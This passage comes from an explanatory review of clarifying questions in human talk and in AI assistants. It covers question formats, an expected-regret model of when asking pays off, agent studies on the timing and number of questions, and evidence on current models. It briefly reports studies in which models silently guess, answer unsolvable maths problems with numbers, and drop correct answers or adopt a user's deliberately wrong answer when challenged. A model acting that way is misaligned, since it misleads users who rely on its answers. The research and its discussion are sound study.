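| List of options | "The March budget or the March invoices?" | Little, since both readings look reasonable | Pick one | The right file is missing |
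| Question with a reason | "The folder has two March files. Which one should Anna get?" | The folder caused the problem | Read the reason and name the file | The reason is long or blames the user |
| Stated assumption | "I'm taking 'the March file' to mean the budget, so I've attached that to a draft." | None, since the model made the choice | Nothing, unless it is wrong | The user doesn't notice it |

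The open request fails because it doesn't mention the file. The user might reply with Anna's surname or explain what the email should say, and the model would have to ask again. But an open request is reasonable if the model can't make sense of the message at all, for instance because the user pasted in half a sentence. People ask the most specific question they can, but that doesn't mean they should invent a guess.

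The choice of question word matters in a restricted request. In one of Kendrick's recordings, Kate tries to point someone out to Fabrice and asks if he can see "the wall". He asks "Which wall", and she points to it. According to Kendrick, "which" shows that the listener has found more than one possibility, while "what" shows that they can't identify the thing at all. The user can therefore infer from "Which March file?" that there are several, whereas "What March file?" suggests that the model can't find one, and might even sound as if it doubts that the file exists. Neither version names the files, so a user who has forgotten about the invoices may just answer "The March one".

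Lists of options avoid that problem, but they are rare in speech. Kendrick found none among the 175 English cases that could be compared with other languages. Dingemanse and colleagues (2014) mention them only in a note, with examples such as "the one sitting or the one walking?" They point out that lists reduce the risk of rejection and avoid putting either person on the spot. Lists may be rare because a listener usually has one best guess and would have to think of the alternatives. A model can search the folder and list every match, and the user can reread a written list. Lists may therefore suit chat much better than their rarity in speech suggests.

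A reason for asking is most useful when it also helps the user answer. "One of the two March files contains salaries. Which one should Anna get?" gives the user a fact that might change their choice. "I want to make sure I get this right" only makes the question longer. In both cases the model explains why it is asking, rather than asking the user to justify the request.

A stated assumption lets the user decide whether any repair is needed. It has to be specific enough to check, so the model should say "the budget" rather than "the file you requested." The assumption should also appear where the user will see it, before any step that can't be undone. If the model mentions that it used the budget only in the last paragraph of a five-paragraph report, the user may forward the report to Anna before reading that far.

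The model can also combine formats, as people sometimes do, by asking a question and then suggesting an answer. In a conversation in Siwu, a language of Ghana, Aku hears that Kodzo is at his sibling's house. Aku asks whose house that is and immediately suggests a name, Kuma. In the file example, the model could ask "Which March file? The budget?" The user can say yes, but the first question makes it just as natural to name another file. English speakers do something similar when they trail off with "or" after a guess. In writing, a model could ask "The budget, or another one?"

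### When guesses and lists go wrong

A guess can steer the user, because agreeing is the easiest reply. The risk is smaller when the user already knows the answer. If the model asks "The March budget?", a user who wants Anna to have the invoices will probably correct it. But "A formal note, I assume?" asks about something the user may never have considered. They may say yes to get on with the task, and end up with the model's preference instead of their own. A question that gives both choices equal weight, such as "Formal or friendly?", is safer in that case.

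The wording of a guess can also express an opinion. "The budget with the wrong totals?" might identify the right file and still annoy the person who wrote it. For the same reason, guesses about motives are riskier than guesses about files. "You want Anna to approve it?" might be useful, but it could also sound like doubt about the user's authority to approve it.

Lists have the opposite weakness, since they can look complete when they aren't. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) uses simulated users to compare several ways an AI agent can ask questions before it turns someone's planning problem into mathematics. In one, the agent offers three options, and the user has to choose the closest even if none is right. Another adds a fourth option for a free-form correction.

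Without the fourth option, the list can do more damage than an open request. If the user wanted a March forecast saved in another folder but can only click "budget" or "invoices", the model gets a clear but wrong answer and has no reason to ask again. In an ordinary chat the user could type something else, although people in a hurry may not. Adding "or something else?" makes that choice explicit and adds only a few words.

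A different objection, which the anthropologist Elinor Ochs made in 1984 in work on clarification and culture, is that guessing at someone's meaning is not the usual approach everywhere. Dingemanse and colleagues cite this work for the point that caregivers may avoid guessing what infants mean in a society that doesn't see infants as having their own intentions. Ochs's *Talking to children in Western Samoa* compares how caregivers there and in English-speaking middle-class families talk with young children, including how they clarify what a child has said.

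The pattern may extend to adults. Mageo, reviewing a book by Ochs, reports that Samoans prefer asking for a remark to be repeated, a "minimal grasp" strategy, to making an "expressed guess". Duranti writes that even adults seem to prefer not to guess explicitly at another person's unclear intentions. They instead interpret words by their consequences and by the relationship between the people involved.

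This is consistent with the 12-language study, which didn't include Samoan. That study found the same three types and the same effects of noise and distraction in every language it covered, but reported that languages may differ in how often people use each type. Communities can share these formats and still have their own rules about who may guess at whose meaning. For a user who finds guesses presumptuous, "Which March file?" would be better than "The March budget?" and still much clearer than "Can you clarify?" But the Samoan research is about people, and a guess about a file may seem less intrusive than a guess about what someone is thinking.

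### Tests with AI systems

The most direct comparison of wordings predates today's models. In *Resilient Chatbots*, Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues (2019) asked 203 online workers to judge how a chatbot should recover from a misunderstanding. Chatbots then typically matched each message to one of a fixed set of tasks. In the banking scenario, a customer wants to add their daughter to a credit card, but the chatbot treats this as a request to add a new card.

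The researchers wrote eight responses for the chatbot. It could answer based on its best guess without mentioning any doubt, repeat its opening prompt, ask the customer to confirm the guess, list options, or pass the customer to a human. The other three responses explained the problem, for example by highlighting the words "add" and "card", which had misled the chatbot. Participants saw two conversations at a time, chose the one they found more appealing and gave their reasons. The conversations were about banking, shopping or travel, and half ended with the chatbot failing again.

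People generally favoured chatbots that offered options or explanations. Ashktorab and colleagues say this is because the chatbot took the initiative and the customer learned something they could act on. Both reasons fit the findings on human repair, where a more specific question shifts work to the person asking.

The result is less useful for comparing a list with a single guess. When the chatbot asked for confirmation, its guess was wrong, and the customer typed the same fuller request whatever the chatbot did. Participants therefore never saw a "yes" resolve the misunderstanding. They were also judging someone else's conversation. A reader may admire a clear explanation of which words caused the trouble, but the person who wrote them might take it as criticism.

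Ashktorab and colleagues also cite an earlier robot study in which people preferred the robot to ignore its uncertainty and carry on until they corrected it. This gives some support to acting on an assumption, but if the robot doesn't state the assumption, people have to discover it for themselves.

*Troubleshooting Conversations* (2024) comes closer to comparing open requests with guesses. It examined three ways for a chatbot to handle a misunderstanding: asking the user to rephrase, suggesting what they might have meant, and being polite. Suggestions made the chatbot seem more accurate and likable. "Please rephrase" leaves the user to find the problem, much as "Can you clarify?" does, so this result agrees with the ranking from human conversation.

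Combining methods may work better still. *System and user strategies to repair conversational breakdowns of spoken dialogue* (2024), a review of research on voice systems, reports that using several repair strategies together is more effective than using one. It also notes that differences in methods and terminology can produce inconsistent findings, which make studies hard to compare.

Recent work with language models mostly doesn't test which ways of asking keep the exchange cooperative. Zheng and colleagues compared two-option questions with no questions, so their experiment can't show whether a guess or a stated assumption would have done better.

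Some evidence supports giving an answer together with the question. In one of the health studies by Sayres and colleagues, 12 people used an assistant that showed an answer and clarifying questions at the same time. Six preferred the answer in a separate column, and four preferred it directly above the questions. But everyone preferred to have the answer open from the start instead of hidden behind a button, and some hadn't realised that they could open it. This differs from the earlier study, in which most participants preferred an assistant that asked before answering. The two results are compatible if people want the questions to be prominent but still want to see the answer. Both studies were very small.

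*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) tests something closer to a stated assumption. It trains a model to list possible interpretations of a request along with answers, and compares this with asking a clarifying question first. Even the best version of asking scored lower, partly because the questions were poorly targeted and partly because the simulated users gave incomplete replies, which real users might not have done. The paper suggests that questions may still be better for extremely vague requests with many possible meanings. It also notes that people may not prefer the format that scores best on automatic measures, and that their preference might depend on their expertise, the task and how much time they have.

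No single format is likely to suit everyone, and the same person may want different treatment at work and at home. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI assistants could learn such preferences over four months of simulated conversations, including how to request missing information and when to act without asking. The four simulated users were based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, so their preferences don't show what real users want. Most memory systems helped the assistants little. One that kept its notes in files did better, but it also applied preferences where they didn't belong, such as using a work preference in personal life. Even with the right preference available, assistants were hard to move from their default habits, so a user who says "just give me your best guess" can't yet rely on getting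 one every time.

### Which advice has been tested?

The resulting advice has very uneven support. Advice labeled "inferred" is based on human conversation or the logic of the format, not on a test of how users react to an AI system.

| Advice | Support |
|---|---|
| Suggest possible meanings instead of asking the user to rephrase | Tested with chatbots by Ashktorab and colleagues and in *Troubleshooting Conversations* |
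| Explain what caused the confusion | Tested by Ashktorab and colleagues, but only in written scenarios |
| Offer two relevant options when the user hasn't stated a preference | Tested by Zheng and colleagues, but only against no questions |
| Keep an answer visible beside the question | Tested by Sayres and colleagues with 12 people |
| Offer a single guess when one reading is much more likely | Inferred |
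| Put the guess briefly and in the user's own words | Inferred |
| Describe the circumstances, not a fault in the user's wording | Inferred |
| Leave room for an answer that isn't on the list | Inferred |
| Ask something more specific if the first question fails | Inferred |
| State an assumption before acting on it irreversibly | Inferred; *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* used automatic measures |

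Much of the inferred advice is safe to follow anyway, because it adds a few words at most. The choice between a single guess and a list is harder. English speakers use guesses more than any other format, while people judging chatbots liked lists. None of these experiments compared a list with a correct guess. Until one does, a sensible compromise is to put the most likely reading first and name the alternative: "The March budget, or did you want the invoices?"

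## When is asking worth its cost?

A clarifying question is worth asking when acting without the answer would probably cause more trouble than asking. People seem to roughly follow this principle, since they ask more when they are unsure what someone wants and when a mistake would be serious. For AI agents, the evidence supports asking a few questions near the start of a task, but it comes mostly from simulated users, who don't get annoyed.

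### What a person stands to lose by not asking

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender doesn't know whether the customer wants a cocktail or a soft drink. Listing every drink would cover both but take longer than listing only the cocktails, which wouldn't help a customer who wants a soft drink. The bartender could also ask which kind the customer wants.

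The model uses expected regret to predict how likely the bartender is to ask. Expected regret is how much worse, on average, the bartender's best available answer is than the answer they would give if they knew what the customer wanted.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g | The customer's goal (a cocktail or a soft drink) |
| P(g) | How probable the bartender thinks that goal is |
| ε | The probability of the less likely goal, at most 0.5 |
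| r | A direct answer, meaning any reply except a clarifying question |
| δ | The cost of giving the full list |
| U(g, r) | The value of answer r if the goal is g |
| r* | The direct answer with the highest average value |
| c | The threshold, or the regret at which asking and answering are equally likely |
| τ | The slope, or how sharply the chance of asking rises around the threshold |

A list of only the right kind of drink has a value of 1, and a list of only the wrong kind has a value of 0. The full list has a value of 1 − δ whatever the customer wants. For each goal, the regret is the value of the best answer to that goal minus the value of r*. Expected regret averages this over the goals:

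ExpRegret(r*) = Σ P(g) × [max U(g, r) − U(g, r*)]

The probability of asking is then:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ × (ExpRegret(r*) − c)))

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the customer wants a soft drink, and listing every drink carries a penalty of 0.3. Listing only cocktails is worth 0.6 on average, listing only soft drinks 0.4, and listing everything 0.7, so the full list is best. It falls 0.3 short of the ideal answer whichever kind of drink the customer wants, so the expected regret is 0.3. With a threshold of 0.2 and a slope of 5, the bartender asks about 62% of the time. In a bar with fewer drinks, where the penalty is only 0.1, the regret is also 0.1. The bartender is just as unsure what the customer wants, but asks only about 38% of the time because the full list is now closer to the ideal answer.

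With these values, expected regret always equals the smaller of ε and δ. The bartender therefore has good reason to ask only if they are unsure about the goal and the safe answer has a large drawback.

### Two experiments

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this with 125 people, who each read four scenarios like the one in the bar and chose among the four replies. Each scenario offered four or eight options and indicated either that customers were equally likely to want each kind or that they almost certainly wanted one of them. People asked more often when they were unsure of the goal and there were eight options. With four options, uncertainty did not reliably affect how often they asked, but it made them more likely to give the full list.

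The model reproduces this pattern. Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated ε, δ, a slope of 3.60 and a threshold of 0.18 from people's choices. With these estimates, the formula gives a chance of asking of about 62% with many options and high uncertainty, 49% with many options and low uncertainty, and 44% with few options at either level of uncertainty. Versions of the model that ignored either cost or uncertainty fitted the choices worse.

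The model predicted direct answers less well, because people who had no reason to favour one kind of drink tended to pick the kind the scenario mentioned last. The fitted formula also implies that people would ask about a third of the time when they had nothing to lose. The formula describes choices in these scenarios, and an assistant that followed it exactly would ask many pointless questions.

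The second experiment used instructions instead of questions, which is closer to how people use a model. Tsvilodub and colleagues recruited 120 people and excluded two who failed attention checks. In one scenario, a friend in a small kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to open each cabinet, ask "Which cabinet are the pots in?", or react in other ways. Some scenarios had higher stakes, such as breaking down a door with a sledgehammer when it might be the wrong door.

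A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but more uncertainty did not raise it further. The rating for acting straight away fell by about 26 points with a little uncertainty and by another 8 with more. Some of that fall may be because participants rated each action separately and had to divide their choice among more actions. When mistakes would be more serious, ratings shifted as expected, but only by about 4 points towards asking and 7 away from acting.

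People were less inclined to ask "which" than "how" or "when". Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the answer to a "which" question removes less uncertainty because the number of cabinets is limited. If they are right, people are most willing to skip questions like "Which March file?"

Participants could also react uncooperatively by asking "Why should I do that?", saying "OK" but doing nothing, or simply doing nothing. On average, they rated these three reactions about 43 points lower than asking a clarifying question or acting. Uncertainty raised the rating of the clarifying question by 23 points more than that of the "why" question, so being unsure didn't make people more willing to ask just any question. Tsvilodub and colleagues expect a listener to hear the "why" question as a challenge to the instruction, with social costs for the person who asks it.

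This result agrees with the research on requests for a justification, but it shows what people avoid saying to a friend, not how the friend would feel. "Why should I do that?" is also unusually blunt. "What are you cooking?" might have scored much higher, because the answer would help the person choose a pot.

### Social cost as a higher threshold

Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that asking takes time and may make the asker look incompetent to a superior. They say the threshold c could represent these drawbacks, but they didn't test this. The example below uses invented numbers and extends their model to include the burden on the user who has to answer.

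Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to "the March file" meaning the budget, and choosing the right file is worth 1. If the model only drafts the email, choosing the wrong file is worth 0 because the user can swap it, so the expected regret of choosing the budget is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If the model sends the email immediately, choosing the wrong file is worth −2 because it may show Anna figures she shouldn't see. The difference in value between the right and wrong files is then 3, so the expected regret is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

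Without any social cost, the threshold is 0.2. Suppose a vague question annoys the user enough to raise it to 0.35, while a specific guess raises it only to 0.25. With a slope of 5, the chances of asking are:

| Action | "Can you clarify?" (threshold 0.35) | "The March budget?" (threshold 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare a draft (regret 0.2) | 32% | 44% |
| Send an email that can't be recalled (regret 0.6) | 78% | 85% |

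The better question makes asking more worthwhile in both rows, but whether the action can be reversed matters much more. Under a strict rule of asking whenever regret exceeds the threshold, the model would ask before sending the email but not before preparing the draft, whichever wording it used. Wording would change the decision only when regret fell between 0.25 and 0.35.

Instead of asking, a model can also reduce the regret from a wrong guess, for example by preparing a draft and stating its assumption. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that they made up 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models. But a mistake that the user can undo may still waste hours of work.

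Users tend to like relevant questions, so the social cost of asking one could even be negative, which would lower the threshold for asking. But a threshold based only on satisfaction would not account for the drop in checking that Zheng and colleagues found.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave AI agents a strict rule of this kind. Expected regret assumes that asking would reveal everything the agent needs to know, but a single question often reveals only part of it. Their agent therefore estimates the value of each possible question. For each likely answer, it estimates how good its best action would be after hearing that answer. It then averages these estimates and subtracts the value of its best action now. It asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise it acts. A question has no value under this rule if no answer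 would change what the agent does. For example, asking which March file the user meant has no value if Anna is going to get both anyway.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers chose the cost of each question themselves. Their result shows that an agent can weigh a cost it has been given, but researchers still need to measure how much a question costs a real user.

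### How many questions to ask

When people ask about something they didn't hear or understand, one question is usually enough. In *Extending Sequences of Other-initiated Repair in Finnish Conversation*, Haakana, Kurhila and colleagues examined 458 repairs in everyday talk. Only 42 needed a second repair initiation, and very few needed a third. The researchers note that Schegloff never found more than three initiations for one problem in his recordings.

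The format of a question affected how often it needed a follow-up. Only 1 of 115 candidate understandings needed one, compared with 10 of 47 questions that combined a question word with a repeat, such as "Which March file?" Open requests also did well, with 10 of 155 needing a follow-up, but mostly because they dealt with mishearing, which the speaker could fix by repeating the words. A typed chat has no mishearing to fix, so a model that asks "Can you clarify?" there doesn't have that advantage.

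Longer sequences are more common in some settings. Skedsmo (2020), in *Multiple Other-Initiations of Repair in Norwegian Sign Language*, found that 68% of 112 repair initiations belonged to sequences with more than one initiation. The conversations were in groups, so several people could ask about the same thing. The percentage is also inflated relative to the Finnish figure because it counts initiations, so a sequence with three of them counts three times. Haakana and colleagues add that very long repairs can occur when people don't share a first language.

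These findings concern repeated attempts to solve one problem. They suggest that after asking twice which file the user means, a model should try something else, such as showing the files. They don't limit how many separate things a model may ask about, and a large project may have dozens of unclear points.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues nevertheless set a limit in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They classify a response with up to three questions as "clarify" and one with more than three as "interrogate". They chose this definition for sorting responses and didn't test whether users lose patience at the fourth question.

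For short factual requests, one question is often enough for a model too. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had models question simulated users whose requests had several possible meanings. Most of the models that did well asked about 1 to 1.6 questions per request. GPT-4.1 identified the right meaning 79% of the time with an average of 1.2 questions, while K2-Think V2 did so 74% of the time with 4.1. K2-Think V2 also scored far worse overall, though mainly because the scoring penalizes every word a model writes. That penalty is a poor measure of how annoyed a user would be, since a short question can irritate someone more than a long one.

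The right number of questions also depends on the user. When the simulated users gave vague replies, one model went from asking about one question per request to two, and still identified the right meaning less often. Stopping after one question may suit a user who answers clearly but leave a vaguer user with the wrong result.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that coding agents' success levelled off as they asked more questions, while the share that users could answer fell. A question the user can't answer wastes time and may embarrass them by exposing something they don't know. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet models learned about as much from four questions as Qwen 3 did from six, because they read the existing code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. In the file example, before asking anything, the model could check which March file the user edited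 that morning.

On larger jobs, agents may stop asking too soon. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. Agents received incomplete requests and could ask a simulated client unlimited questions. They typically stopped after fully learning only 34% to 54% of the missing requirements, depending on the model. They could sometimes infer the rest, but a fixed limit of three questions would make little sense for jobs this large.

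### One at a time or all together

Asking one question at a time lets the model choose each question based on the previous answers. If the user says that Anna needs the invoices, the model no longer has to ask whether to hide the salaries in the budget. Dong and colleagues' rule does this by recalculating the value of every remaining question after each answer. A batch of questions may include some that turn out to be unnecessary, but it interrupts the user only once.

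Whether a model should ask its questions in a batch or one at a time depends on how much effort an interruption takes compared with an answer. Suppose each interruption takes the user f units of effort and each answer takes e more. A batch of four questions takes f + 4e. If the model asks one at a time and can stop after two, the total is 2f + 2e. The batch takes less effort when f is more than twice e, meaning that one interruption takes more effort than answering two extra questions. Single questions are better for someone already chatting with the model, because an interruption then takes almost no effort. If the user has left an agent to work and gone to do something else, the batch is probably better.

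Interruptions can take a lot of that second user's time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. When recovery takes this long, even a long batch of questions is better than two questions asked separately.

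Grouping questions by topic is a compromise between asking them all at once and asking them one at a time. Li and colleagues told their agents to keep to one decision per message, group closely related questions, and avoid opening with a general questionnaire. They didn't compare this arrangement with others, so their results don't show that it is the best. Grouping does let the user think about one subject at a time, and an answer can still make later questions unnecessary.

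### At the start or midway through the work

Asking early replaces some of the work that users would otherwise do later. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes a small study of a system that questions users before it writes anything. One participant, who had needed five turns to correct an ordinary assistant's misunderstandings, answered three rounds of questions from the new system and then made no corrections. Answering questions in advance may still feel different from correcting a mistake.

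How quickly information loses its value depends on what is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from agents' instructions and supplied it at a chosen point in the work, across 84 task versions and more than 6,000 runs. The results were clearest for short tasks of 6 to 20 actions, where they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

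| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, such as what to produce | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| The input, such as which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% |

An agent that misunderstands the goal goes wrong from the start, so most of the benefit of asking about the goal is gone within the first third of the work. Questions about an input, such as "Which March file?", can wait a little longer than questions about the goal, such as "Do you want a summary or the full figures?" The agent can sometimes find the right input by exploring, and if it uses the wrong one, it only has to redo the steps that used it.

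Gulati and colleagues go further in their summary, claiming that agents do worse when they receive information after the midpoint of a task than when they never receive it. Their detailed results don't consistently support this. In the coding tasks, agents given the goal after 90% of the work still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% without it. In a set of office tasks, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. The agents also received the information without having to ask, so the study measured how much an answer helps at each point, but not the burden of interrupting the user.

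Li and colleagues compared agents that asked all their questions before coding with agents that could keep asking as they worked, and counted how many of the 100 tasks ended with code that passed every test.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6 | 5 |
| Questions allowed throughout the work | 26 | 13 |
| Questions only before coding | 49 | 39 |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

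Both models did much better with questions than without, and better still when they had to finish asking before they started coding. Li and colleagues think that agents that ask while coding may confuse abandoned assumptions with the current requirements. These were two of the lowest-scoring of the nine models they tested, so stronger models might handle late answers better. The simulated client was always available, which makes asking throughout look more convenient than it would be with a real client.

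Real clients and freelancers also seem to settle many details early. In the Upwork conversations where requirements emerged after the initial request, an average of 69% of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the exchange. Almost a third came up later, and an agent can't ask at the start about a problem it only discovers halfway through.

An agent that must ask a question late can at least wait for a natural break in the user's work. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days while an assistant offered 229 unrequested suggestions about their code. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at breaks, such as just after they had saved a finished piece of work, but dismissed 62% of those in the middle of a task. Some of the mid-task suggestions appeared right after a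 developer had rejected one of the assistant's edits, so irritation may explain part of the difference. A suggestion is also easier to ignore than a question the agent needs answered. An agent that can carry on with another part of the job could hold its question until the next break, but one that is about to do something irreversible should ask immediately.

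## How do today's models ask, and what are they trained and told to do?

When a request is unclear, AI models tend to guess what it means and answer without saying they guessed. Some ask too often once developers prompt or train them to ask. A likely cause of the guessing is that people who rate replies for training usually judge one reply at a time, and a complete answer looks better than a question. Researchers have trained small models to ask more by scoring how the conversation turns out, but those scores depend little on how a question sounds to the user.

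### Answering on a silent guess

Herlihy and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot, "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?" The chatbot can say yes without knowing the outfit or the event, list everything that might matter, or ask what the user is wearing and what the dress code is. The researchers used a language model to sort 600 real requests to chatbots and found that more than 23% left out something essential to a good answer. GPT-4 still answered most such requests directly.

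Omar Shaikh and co-authors reported in 2024 that language models do little grounding. In a follow-up, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and conversations in which a person played the assistant. The researchers checked a language model's labels against their own on a small sample, then used the model to label the function of each turn.

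| Share of turns | AI assistant | Human playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies something | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies something | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rewords an earlier request | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant says more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that models are three times less likely than humans to clarify, but that figure compares the models with their own users. The human assistants clarified as rarely as the models did, so asking few clarifying questions isn't a fault in itself.

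The corrections are better evidence of a problem, because users of AI assistants had to make six times as many. The human assistants also asked more follow-up questions, which seek extra information without suggesting that anything was unclear. Users of human assistants asked 1.7 times as many follow-up questions as their assistants did, while users of AI assistants asked almost 16 times as many as theirs did. The human assistants may therefore have avoided misunderstandings mainly by asking things like "Formal or friendly?", whereas the AI assistants wrote long answers that covered several possibilities. But the two groups of users had different tasks, and the researchers at first found it hard to tell clarifying questions from follow-ups.

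Misunderstandings also clustered. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of first turns showed a user dealing with a misunderstanding, but after one such turn, the next had a 30% chance of being another. About 11% of sessions by returning users began with the user retrying something they had asked within the previous half hour. Counting only corrections inside a conversation would miss these users, who gave up and started again.

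Shaikh and colleagues turned some of the ChatGPT logs into RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages. Some, such as a piece of code with no instructions, call for a clarifying question, while others call for a follow-up question or a plain answer. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, scored 23% on average, compared with 33% for choosing at random. They responded correctly to 96% of the messages that needed no question but only 2% of the rest.

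RIFTS probably overstates the fault. It counts a message as needing a clarifying question if the original user went on to correct or clarify something, and whether they did depended partly on the model they were using. In one of the messages, the user asks for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. A model that can look up recent results could answer this without asking anything.

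The models in RIFTS are old, but the coding agents in the 2026 logs that Baumann and colleagues collected rarely asked for clarification either.

### Asking too much or too vaguely

Models sometimes ask where a person would carry on. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, compared models and people in a building game based on Minecraft. An architect who can see the finished structure tells a builder which coloured blocks to place. In 100 games between people, the researchers found 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, and only one of them came near anything the builder later asked about. Often the builder had no reason to ask. For example, when an architect says "that's perfect", it hardly matters which block "that" refers to.

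Madge and colleagues then gave models the same moments from the games. Of the 40 phrases, 16 referred to objects or places in the game, such as "the red end". The human builders asked about none of these 16, while the model Llama 3.3 asked five relevant questions. Some such questions would have saved work. When one architect mentioned "the previous one", the human builder guessed wrong and had to redo the blocks, but a model asked which of two placements the architect meant.

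People asked more than the models did about task details the architect had left out, such as colour or direction. They also often built something and then asked "like that?", which none of the models did. Building first and then checking is similar to stating an assumption, and it works well in a game where removing a block is easy.

The models' questions were also longer. Where a human builder asked "what color blocks?", a model asked about the colour and whether to remove any existing blocks at three sets of coordinates. Where a human asked how two blocks should be oriented, a model asked about the orientation of the blocks already in place, which it should have been able to work out from the description of the current game state in its prompt.

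This is weak evidence that models ask too much by habit, because the prompt required them to include a question if an instruction was potentially unclear. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* cites the study for the stronger claim that models often ask generic and shallow questions. Madge and colleagues don't describe the questions that way, and most of the ones they quote are quite specific.

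In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B: an unmodified one, one with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, and one with special training. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". People also spent slightly longer on the task with it than with the unmodified one.

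### Five models and a set of impossible sums

*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* tests whether models notice trouble and how they respond when the user questions an answer. It uses 5,111 short maths problems, of which 2,600 have no solution. In one of the unsolvable problems, Faye puts pencils and crayons into 16 rows with −6 crayons in each row, and the model has to say how many crayons she has. Claude multiplied the numbers and answered −96.

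After each answer, the user challenged the model in one of three ways. "Are you sure?" is much like an open request because it doesn't specify where the problem is. "Are you sure that −96 is correct?" points to the answer. "Shouldn't it be 36?" suggests a different answer, which the researchers deliberately chose to be wrong.

| Model | Solvable problems answered correctly | Unsolvable problems handled properly | Correct answers to solvable problems kept after a challenge |
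|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–100% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63–92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 95% | 18% | 57–69% |

To handle an unsolvable problem properly, a model had to reply in words without committing to an answer, such as "I cannot provide an answer to this question". It didn't have to ask anything, so these figures measure whether models signal a problem rather than whether they ask good questions. The researchers also told the models to put their final answer in a box, which may have encouraged them to produce a number.

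Claude mentioned the flaw in the problem in about 70% of its wrong answers to unsolvable problems, GPT-4o in 60% and Phi-4 in 42%. These are rough estimates, because the program that detected such mentions was right only about three quarters of the time. A user might learn that something is wrong with Faye's problem by reading the whole reply, but not by looking only at the boxed answer.

The challenges exposed two opposite weaknesses. When the user asked "Are you sure?", DeepSeek kept only 57% of its correct answers and Mistral kept 64%, so a user who was just curious could easily end up with a worse answer. But DeepSeek's tendency to change answers also led it to correct 62–70% of its wrong answers to solvable problems. GPT-4o rarely dropped a correct answer, but it also kept more than 70% of its wrong ones.

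Claude's behaviour depended on what the user suggested. On the unsolvable problems, it corrected at least a third of its wrong answers after the two neutral challenges but only 13% when the user proposed 36. It gave 36 as the answer to 1,127 of these problems.

These results matter for any model that guesses first and relies on the user to correct it. However, a model could fail this test and still handle ordinary corrections well, because "Are you sure?" gives it no new information, unlike a correction such as "No, the invoices", which identifies exactly what to change.

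Stronger models have appeared since. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists GPT-6.2, which came several generations after GPT-4o, among OpenAI's November 2026 releases. The percentages may be quite different for such models, but the two weaknesses are still worth testing for.

### Why a guess wins when people rate single replies

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare possible replies to the same message, and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) points out that raters normally see the conversation so far and judge only the next reply. A rater might then compare "Which March file?" with a message that says the file is on its way. The second looks more helpful, and the rater never finds out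 that Anna got the wrong file.

Herlihy and colleagues add that raters may not know what the original user wanted, so they can't tell whether a guess was right. Raters may also like long, detailed answers more than users do. If so, single ratings would encourage both guessing without asking and trying to cover every possibility. This is consistent with AI assistants saying more than the user had asked for in 45% of turns.

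Shaikh and colleagues suggest that language models lean towards carrying out instructions even before this kind of training, probably because they learn from many how-to articles. Better ratings might therefore have to overcome an existing habit as well as avoid creating a new one. All of this is conjecture about commercial models, but researchers can test the effect of the ratings by training small models in different ways.

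### Scoring what happens next

Zhang and colleagues replaced single ratings with a method that looks one exchange further ahead. It works as follows:

1. Take a question to which different people have given different acceptable answers. Treat each answer as what one simulated user wants to know.
2. Have the model write several possible clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have a second model play each user and reply to each clarifying question.
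4. Generate a final answer for each user, based on their reply.
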